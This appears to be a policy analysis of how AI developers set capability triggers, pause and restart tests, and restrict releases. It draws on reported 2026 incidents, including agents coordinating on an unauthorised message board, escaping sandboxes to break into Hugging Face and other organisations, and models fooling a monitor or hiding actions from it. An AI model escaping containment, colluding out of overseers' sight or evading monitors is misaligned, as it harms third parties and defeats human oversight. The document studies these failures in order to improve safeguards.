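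A commitment can shorten a developer's response by prompting it to prepare before the trigger is reached. In Painter's experience, executives are more willing to hire security and safety staff once they see that missing safeguards could delay the company's next model. Temporary measures can also shorten the response. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could block some of a model's answers, switch users to a weaker model for certain subjects, or move the weights to an isolated network while it built permanent safeguards. If these measures could not give the same level of assurance as the permanent ones, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete the weights. Blocking answers on one subject may take days instead of months, so a developer with such measures ready can still act in time if its trigger is set much later.

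### Capability buffers

The gap between a trigger and the capability threshold is often called a capability buffer. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes gave two reasons developers need one. Before starting and paying for a huge training run, a developer wants to know whether the resulting model could be dangerous. A finished model can also become more capable when people spend months working out how to use it. A buffer large enough for one of these may be too small for the other.

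She described two ways to set the trigger. A developer can define the dangerous level clearly and set the trigger far enough below it to leave a buffer. Or it can choose the hardest test that it is confident a model will pass before becoming dangerous, and replace that test with harder ones as it learns more. Working down from the dangerous level makes the size of the buffer explicit, but someone has to estimate how quickly models will cross it. Starting from the hardest test avoids that estimate at first, though the developer can't be sure how much time it will have to act.

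Barnes also suggested making the test easier in a controlled way. Testers could give the model hints, break the task into steps, or let it use an enormous amount of computing power. The model will probably succeed with this help before it can succeed alone, and the gap between the two is the buffer. For example, if a model can break into a practice network only when an expert tells it which flaw to look for, the developer knows which ability is missing and can watch for it. The developer still has to find out from earlier models how long that gap usually lasts.

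Barnes thought the main obstacle was the lack of a good scale for measuring dangerous abilities. Researchers can't extend a trend towards dangerous levels unless a step near the bottom of the scale means the same as a step near the top. They already have neat trends for how well models predict text, but she pointed out that nobody knows how those numbers relate to risk.

She thought an alarm was worth having even if it went off only once the dangerous ability had arrived, because the worst consequences might not follow at once and something could still be done. This argument is more convincing for some dangers than others. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and time in a laboratory, and the developer could restrict the model in the meantime, but a model that can break into computer systems may do damage within hours.

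### How Anthropic's safety margin changed

Anthropic has tried to build a margin into its policies, but it gave up the most precise version. The policies use a measure called effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. If better methods give a developer the performance that would once have taken four times the computing power, its effective compute has risen fourfold.

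| Policy | Testing interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Trigger set about six times below the level of concern, in effective compute |
| Version 2.0, October 2024 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | No fixed number; informal forecasts |
| Version 2.2, May 2025 | Same as version 2.0 | Allowance for later improvements, and an early checkpoint for AI research |
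| Version 3.4, July 2026 | No fixed interval | No fixed number |

In the original version, Anthropic deliberately made the buffer (a sixfold increase in effective compute) larger than the testing interval (a fourfold increase). In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger in one test and is at nearly four times the trigger level by the next. Its effective compute can then grow by about another factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) before it reaches the level of concern, so training can continue while testers finish their work.

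This kind of buffer runs out sooner when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's later example of a normal year, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. Testing every three months leaves about seven months for everything else. If progress is twice as fast, the buffer lasts about five months, which leaves two. A single training run can use up the buffer even faster, because the total compute used in a run grows sixfold over its last five sixths.

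The buffer in the original policy didn't have to last until new safeguards were ready, because Anthropic had committed to pause training if they weren't. The policy also covered mistakes. If a model had already passed the next danger level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and bring in senior staff, including the chief executive, to decide whether to delete them. If a deployed model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses were safe. The company expected that, because of the buffer, it usually wouldn't have to withdraw the model altogether.

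In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic explains in the current policy's list of changes that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. It also thought the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

Both reasons are fair, but the longer interval added three months to the worst-case response time when growth was apparently speeding up, according to METR's figures. Anthropic could partly avoid the choice between frequent and thorough testing by running quick tests often and thorough ones only when the quick tests showed a large gain. Its 2025 policies did something similar, using preliminary checks to decide whether a model needed full testing. Dropping a number that nobody could justify was more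 honest than keeping it. But without one, outsiders can't calculate whether Anthropic's margin is large enough, and Anthropic still needs its own estimate to know when to start work on safeguards.

The 2025 policies also had an early trigger for automated AI research. Anthropic set a checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. It aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached the checkpoint, and would then begin testing for the full research threshold. If a model fell just below any of the policy's thresholds, the officer in charge of the policy could require the next round of testing before the usual fourfold growth. This approach is close to the worked example, except that Anthropic didn't estimate the time between the checkpoint and the threshold.

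Little of this remains in version 3.4. Anthropic now commits to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. A model that staff start using just after that date could go about seven months without being covered by a Risk Report. The gap can be shorter, because Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already publicly analysed.

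These deadlines govern when Anthropic reports its conclusions. Anthropic may test far more often than it reports, but the policy doesn't commit it to do so. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic has made its determination, so a slow assessment also delays publication. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, which would trigger milder versions of the safeguards. Such thresholds would restore some of the lead time that the 2025 checkpoint was meant to provide.

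### What shortens the lead time without anyone noticing

Poor elicitation delays the trigger. If testers bring out only half of a model's ability, as measured by its time horizon, the model can already do 4-hour tasks when their results reach the 2-hour trigger. The developer has then lost one doubling time in which to act, without knowing it. If users later double the model's time horizon by connecting it to better software, the developer loses another.

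| Doubling time | Lead time the developer expects | With weak elicitation | With weak elicitation and later tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 89 days | About 9 months | About 6 months | About 3 months |

If both errors occur, the 13-month response is too slow at every rate of growth. Even when growth is slow, the 2-hour trigger leaves enough time to act only if there is no more than one error.

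It is hard to know how large these errors are in practice. When Barnes's team tested GPT-4, it forecast how quickly the public would find ways to get more out of the model than the testers had. Barnes said on AXRP that the public found fewer ways than the team expected. GPT-4 did improve a good deal, but mostly because OpenAI kept training it, and no single technique made it dramatically more capable. This is mildly reassuring because a developer knows when it has trained a model further and can test it again. But the evidence covers only one model from 2023, and Barnes did not think anyone could rule out a method that nobody had tried yet.

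Anthropic tried to allow for such gains in advance. In 2023, it counted an ability as present if a model could gain it through extra work costing less than 1% as much as its training. In 2025, it allowed for the chance that, in the months after a test, somebody would steal a model or modify it through the company's fine-tuning service. It admitted that these future effects were very difficult to estimate.

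Internal deployment can use up lead time before a model is released. METR's page on time horizons covers public models, so a trend based on their release dates runs behind what companies have in use. OpenAI had the core GPT-4 model about seven months before releasing it. If staff start using a model four months before its release, and the danger comes from internal use, a developer that relies on the public trend has four months less than it thinks. In the example with a seven-month doubling time, the lead time would fall from 21 months to 17, which is still enough. With a four-month doubling time, it would fall from 12 to 8.

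Internal use may also make the next model arrive sooner, so Barnes saw tests of automated AI research partly as a way to judge how large the other buffers need to be. A developer whose staff rely heavily on AI should therefore calculate its lead time from the rate of progress it expects with that help, which may be faster than its past progress. It also needs to finish the most important tests before staff start using a new model widely. If the danger is that a model could sabotage the training of its successors, safeguards that are ready only at release will come too late.

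## When a developer should change or stop its tests

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can cause harm, as it did in 2026. A developer that has problems with a test can repair the test environment, remove some of the model's tools, move the work, restrict who does it and how, pause, or stop running that kind of test. It can set the condition that would trigger each change before testing starts.

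| Change, in rough order of cost | A condition the developer could write beforehand |
|---|---|
| Stronger containment | The model gets out of the test environment in a supervised trial |
| Fewer tools or no internet | Testers can't show that they would notice and stop a run that strays from its permitted targets |
| A more secure site | The developer can't rule out that the model can find and exploit unknown software flaws |
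| Fewer people and methods | An outside tester fails a check of its set-up, or a method produces a model more dangerous than any on release |
| A pause | A model under test enters an outside system without permission, or nobody can explain an alarm within 30 minutes |
| An end to that kind of test | The same failure recurs after repairs, or a safer test would answer the question nearly as well |

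Anthropic has adopted something close to the condition for stronger containment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out practices for organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Before an evaluation, the model should look for weaknesses in its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and then try to escape under close human supervision. The trial takes place without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model gets out, the testers can fix the weakness before an evaluation that may involve thousands of runs.

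Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution. This takes little effort, and OpenAI's experience suggests that it matters a lot. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the worst incident of the year. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. A developer that requires a known solution for every task will learn less about the upper limit of a model's ability, but its agents will have less reason to look for answers elsewhere.

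Removing internet access has a bigger drawback because testers can't see how the model would behave online. Anthropic runs cyber evaluations without internet access by default. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its declared scope.

Moving to a more secure site can be a bigger burden than a short pause. OpenAI's stricter security rules for Astra kept many jobs paused until staff had moved them. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power the monitored models used to produce output.

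Limits on methods make most sense when the experiment is meant to produce a dangerous model. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated, to see what such training does. The model attacked simulated companies and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. None of its actions affected a real system, because another model simulated their results. A developer could require that kind of simulation for any model it has trained to misbehave.

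A pause in testing needs a condition for ending it. Otherwise, the people who most want the results may decide when it has lasted long enough. A developer is also justified in ending a whole kind of test if no result would change what the developer does.

### The incidents of 2026

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving one another messages on a message board and reaching the internet, both without permission. An internal team saw some of this late that month. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security team opened an incident, made repairs and let cybersecurity evaluations resume. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. By 8 July, agents had rebuilt the board and regained internet access, and on 11 July they began breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

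Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR found about 1,200 agents had communicated through the unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they linked it to Hugging Face.

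Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report therefore does little to explain why OpenAI kept going in May and June, when stopping would have done the most good.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The runs took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that designs security tests for AI developers. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about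 an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

The review missed a batch of records. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

| Incident | Scale | Time until the developer recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | About 700 agents in the attack | 8 days after the break-in began; 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access |
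| Anthropic, three organisations | Six runs | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth case | One run | About seven months |

The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given its models internet access. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, although a single run could account for several. A Constellation Research headline describes them as attempted attacks by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular was also the contractor in cases involving Meta and Google. Several developers can depend on the same supplier, so a developer's conditions have to cover tests that other organisations run for it.

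In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September, it had changed its mind and concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that it was not a simulation, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

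The change a developer should make depends on what caused the problem. Anthropic believes that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four cases, so stronger containment is an adequate response to the faulty connection. But containment does not make the model less reckless. That recklessness could cause trouble the next time a barrier fails, and fixing it requires changes to training.

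### How Anthropic paused and restarted

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, as soon as it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the settings in which a model practises its tasks.

It appears to have decided on both measures after the event. Neither of its posts cites a rule that required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that such policies set conditions for halting development when a developer's protections are insufficient. But most of the triggers are dangerous capabilities, and an open connection in a test environment doesn't show that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

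Anthropic restarted internal evaluations once it had new protections in place. The most important was a classifier, an automated detector that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. External evaluations restarted under the new practices for testers. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, although some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

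Anthropic had handled an earlier pause more systematically. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because staff were creating them faster than anyone could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Each needed a new certificate before it could return to training, so the freeze had a clear end for each one. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments stayed in use.

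In November, Anthropic said that its tighter rules had included temporarily suspending some tests with internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed in its stock-market filing that it had delayed pre-training a new model to protect the weights against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would begin in January instead of November.

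Amodei called the delay precautionary and said that no incident had caused it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. He said he might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This statement sets a date for the decision but doesn't specify what progress would be enough.

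Another of Anthropic's new measures is much easier to check. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that the company now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to speed up further development. Amodei also asked the US government to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models. Developers can apply a fixed wait without judging how dangerous a model is, and testers get time to examine the model before staff come to rely on it. But a fixed wait will delay harmless models longer than necessary, and it may still be too short for a dangerous one.

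### How OpenAI paused and restarted

Before OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack, it had paused an internal model built for very long tasks. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

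The pauses after the attack were much larger. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked each kind of job before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

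A written condition explains only part of OpenAI's response. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, so in restricting Astra it was acting on an existing rule before knowing whether the rule applied. The framework has no similar trigger for an escape during a test, and OpenAI said its new approach "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. OpenAI therefore seems not to have committed to the two-week pause in advance.

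OpenAI's frontier governance framework of May 2026, a separate document for regulators, covers little of this work. It applies to models the company has released, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

By September OpenAI did have a relevant rule. Its August monitoring policy tells staff to pause any activity that sets off a top-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this, and the policy called for pausing that activity. OpenAI went further and stopped all training of its most capable models.

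Press reports differ on why OpenAI paused training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, observed that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) cites OpenAI's incident report, which links the pause to the escape of 20 September. The dates support the incident report, because OpenAI says it resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, which would have begun on 20 September. According to TechSpot's headline, OpenAI's "kill switch" failed, so a written rule to stop may not be enough if the stopping mechanism doesn't work.

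OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", without saying which ones. To test its defences, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in places, and the company made repairs. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that there was no known route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That standard is fairly low, since a persistent agent might still exploit a more difficult route. OpenAI partly made up for this by blocking internet access when it resumed.

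Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

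The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI introduced in November for stopping models in its research environments. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before producing any output, and a refusal stops the job. Stopping a model takes at most 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, frontier research models can't run until it is working again.

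### Halting at once and reporting within a day

Biologists with US federal funding must halt an experiment immediately, and notify the authorities within 24 hours, if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research. OpenAI and Anthropic halted their tests about as fast once they recognised their incidents. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on the day of its alert, and Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the first day of its review.

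The developers were slower to report the incidents. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July and had notified the company and disclosed the attack publicly by the next day, so it may have met a 24-hour deadline. Anthropic identified its three cases on Friday 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so for three days nobody there knew to look for stolen passwords.

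The larger difference is that in biology, a suspicion is enough to require action. Under a similar rule, the OpenAI team that saw unauthorised internet access in late May would have had the authority and the duty to stop the run, about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several that the company missed or didn't act on.

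However, a developer can't stop all its testing at every sign of trouble. Anthropic's automated search flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts (about 2%) for a closer look, and a second search of those found only the four known cases. A workable rule would limit the disruption from false alarms by automatically stopping only the run that a monitor flags, and would stop the whole class of tests once someone confirms that a model has entered an outside system.

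An immediate halt also has to happen faster for software than for a virus. In the virus example, the scientist who sees hamsters infecting one another can stop the experiment that afternoon, but Mythos 5's package reached 15 systems in an hour. OpenAI's August policy allows up to 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 for staff to decide, so an agent could keep acting for an hour. Anthropic's classifier is better suited because it blocks the action before a person reviews it.

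AI developers also need a rule for restarting, which the biology policy lacks. OpenAI opened an incident and made repairs in early July, but it resumed evaluations before it understood what the agents had been doing. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, criticises OpenAI for patching the immediate flaws and carrying on. A restart condition could require the developer to explain the failure, show that the repair works against the same model, and get approval from someone whose own work isn't held up by the pause. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

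A report also needs a recipient. A biologist must tell the agency that funds the work, which can withdraw the money. Most AI developers have no such funder. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that developers log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. In July, OpenAI chose the dates its investigators looked at. A company that had agreed to METR's proposal in advance could not do that.

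### Whether stopping leaves a developer in the dark

The main objection to halting tests is that the developer still has the model. Its staff may be using it, someone may steal it, and a rival may soon build another like it. Without tests, the developer doesn't know which safeguards it needs. Anthropic's experience supports this objection somewhat. Its checks before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave so badly, and less testing would presumably have left the company even less prepared.

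However, the tests harmed people who had never agreed to take part. Defenders of ARC's work on GPT-4 had argued that a supervised test is much safer than the release that follows, but the models tested in 2026 lacked protections that customers' versions had. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A single test run could therefore be far more dangerous than a single conversation with a customer, although customers have many more conversations.

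When a test is dangerous, a developer can usually run a safer version instead of giving it up. After the incidents, Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic learned this without endangering anyone. Before doing any harm, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm a real company. Even so, the result is a good reason to keep these models away from an open connection.

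CSIS recommends that Congress fund secure cyber ranges, which are practice networks cut off from the outside, to test skills that a simulation can't capture. Given the recent containment failures, it also accepts that safe tests should not perfectly reproduce real conditions, and it wants evaluators to publish the limits of their results. A developer can allow for those limits by assuming the model is somewhat more capable than the safer test showed.

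The objection to pausing tests is strongest when a developer stops testing a model but continues to use it. A rule for pausing tests should therefore restrict the model's use in the area those tests covered until testing resumes. OpenAI's September pause did this fairly well because it covered internal use of the company's frontier models as well as their training. If nobody is using a model and its weights are secure, going a few weeks without testing it delays the developer but endangers almost nobody.

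### OpenAI's safety-case proposal

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to model development, including training.

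In its case for a training run, a developer might claim that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. It could support this by arguing that the model can't reach the internet, that a monitor would notice if it did, that staff could stop it within a minute, and that it won't become much more capable before the next review. Each claim would need evidence, such as a failed escape attempt or a timed test of the shutdown system.

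The proposal has two advantages. First, the run stops unless someone makes a good argument for continuing, so silence or confusion halts it. Second, the case lists what has to remain true. If OpenAI had written one in spring 2026, it would have had to claim that its agents could not reach the internet or communicate with one another. The events of May would have disproved both claims, and the team that noticed would have known that the case no longer held.

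A well-argued case can still be wrong. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July, but the agents found flaws nobody knew about. The supporting claims can also fail together. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping during a run and the monitor misses 1 escape in 10. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1 in 1,000. If a model capable of escaping can usually evade the monitor too, the chance could be close to 1 in 100. Anthropic found a sign of this problem in its own tests. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated.

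A safety case is harder to rely on for a model in training than for a finished product, because the model keeps changing after the case is written. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the limits of the environment had become more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the model behind the July attack. A safety case should expire after a set amount of training, or sooner if such behaviour increases.

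OpenAI has begun to put the idea into practice in Control Room, where any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The system can block a job, so this requirement is harder to ignore than one in a policy document. Its value depends on who reviews the cases and how strictly. A reviewer who sees hundreds of similar cases may start to approve them by habit, much as some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings.

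Outside assessors could help prevent this. OpenAI has signed agreements with four of them, including METR, which will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their job is to assess and report, so OpenAI appears to keep the decision on whether to continue. The proposal would be much stronger if a run could continue only after an outside assessor had accepted the safety case.

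It also needs a standard that more than one company accepts. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a shared capability limit, with an agreement on what developers must demonstrate before exceeding it. One of his examples was a new way to detect bad behaviour without having to read a model's reasoning. No companies had agreed to this when he published the proposal. Until some do, a rival can keep training with a weaker safety case, or none, while OpenAI loses ground by waiting.

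## When a developer should restrict or withhold a release

A rival with a weaker safety case can release its model sooner, so a cautious developer is under the most pressure when its own model is ready and the developer has to decide who may use it.

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, share it with selected partners, offer it to the public from its own servers, or publish the weights. Each option gives more people access than the one before it and is harder to reverse.

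| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back | What it can't take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Staff, and AI agents working for them | All access | Stolen weights, or damage the model has already done |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has approved | Any partner's access | What partners have already learned from the model |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Access for one user or for everyone | Harm done before anyone notices |
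| Published weights | Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware | Almost nothing | Every copy |

A company that runs a model itself can withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recounts that, soon after Fable's public release, US officials feared users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, presumably because it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. The department later lifted its restrictions, and Anthropic restored public access. A developer that wants to restrict only some users needs to have identity checks in place beforehand.

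Internal deployment is the easiest kind of release to reverse, but it still needs conditions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, because it might get past the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each Astra model must now pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before it becomes widely available to staff as a coding agent.

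### Why published weights need the earliest trigger

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its safeguards. Users can train away the model's refusals, as OpenAI itself did when testing gpt-oss, and the developer can't monitor those users or close their accounts. The model therefore reaches the capability threshold at a lower level of ability than it would if the developer kept the weights private.

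The developer also has to allow for everything people will do with the model later. Suppose a model becomes dangerous under a given kind of release at level *L*, and users could double its ability *k* times before the developer is able to respond. The highest test result at which that release is acceptable is then

*L* / 2^*k*.

In an invented example, a developer's safeguards are good enough for a hosted model that can do tasks of up to 16 hours. Users might double the model's time horizon once before the developer notices and tightens access, so the limit for public access is 8 hours (16 / 2). Without those safeguards, a model that can do 8-hour tasks would be dangerous. If fine-tuning and better software could double the time horizon twice during the years people use the published weights, the limit for publishing them is 2 hours (8 / 2²). In practice, *k*, the number of doublings, is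 very hard to estimate for published weights because people can keep improving them indefinitely.

OpenAI's framework partly reflects this. Under it, publishing a model's weights can require a new assessment even if OpenAI has already released the model in another form. The framework gives fine-tuning as an example of the extra testing such a release may need, and OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was a test of this kind.

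Removing dangerous material from a model's training data may not protect published weights for long either. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) describes a case study of the biological model Evo 2 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. An AI engineer with no background in biology spent a weekend fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, with help from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The work cost about as much as a games console. Making a virus would still take a laboratory, and this was one person's attempt. But the case study suggests that published weights can become more dangerous over time, because newer models make them easier to modify.

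### What developers wrote beforehand and what they did

The table compares six decisions from May 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic called its protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2, which Anthropic used for its earlier models.

| Model and date | Condition written beforehand | Finding | Change | Did the rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 if a model reaches a threshold, or if Anthropic hasn't determined that it is far enough below | Anthropic didn't yet know whether the model needed ASL-3 | Release under ASL-3 | Yes, under the second part of the condition |
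| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | At High in biology, strong security, and misuse safeguards before release | OpenAI treated it as High | Release with safeguards for High | Yes, once OpenAI chose to treat it as High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | At High in cybersecurity, the same, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | OpenAI treated it as High | Release with safeguards for High | Yes, once OpenAI chose to treat it as High |
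| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Apparently none for cyberattacks | The model could find and exploit flaws in critical software | Access for selected companies and agencies only | Apparently not; SecureBio calls the decision ad hoc |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | At Critical, halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Cannot rule out" Critical, then Critical | Partial pause, then a broad release with staged access to advanced cybersecurity abilities | Partly |
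| GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September 2026 | Sufficient safeguards before release, with no stated limit on unauthorised actions | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI shelved the planned October release | Unclear |

The Opus 4 decision followed its rule most closely. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, ASL-3 had to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers, while ASL-2 covered opportunistic theft and included training the model to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company had started preparing for ASL-3 while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet need it. Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but released it under ASL-2.

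In the four cases where a written rule clearly applied, the developer released the model with extra protection. No rule clearly required the two strongest restrictions, those on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that a developer whose framework requires good enough safeguards will usually add safeguards and release the model. A developer that thinks some models should go only to partners needs a separate condition for that. For example, it could promise that when a model finds unreported flaws in widely used software, the software's makers will get access to it several weeks before the public.

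### GPT-6 Astra, step by step

OpenAI's rule for a model like Astra was incomplete. Its April 2025 framework requires a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for that level, but doesn't include those standards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to that level. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

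On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection of the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. This is a fair reading, because the framework requires extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. It requires a complete halt only when a model has reached that level, so OpenAI could continue work that met the new requirements. OpenAI was cautious in treating its inability to rule out Critical much like a forecast that Astra would reach it.

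By 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It also announced that it would revise the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it placed Astra at the Critical level under the old version, although it had expected to finish an update before reaching that level. This is the clearest departure from what OpenAI had written. The expectation was weaker than a promise, but the update would have been the natural place to say what a Critical model needed.

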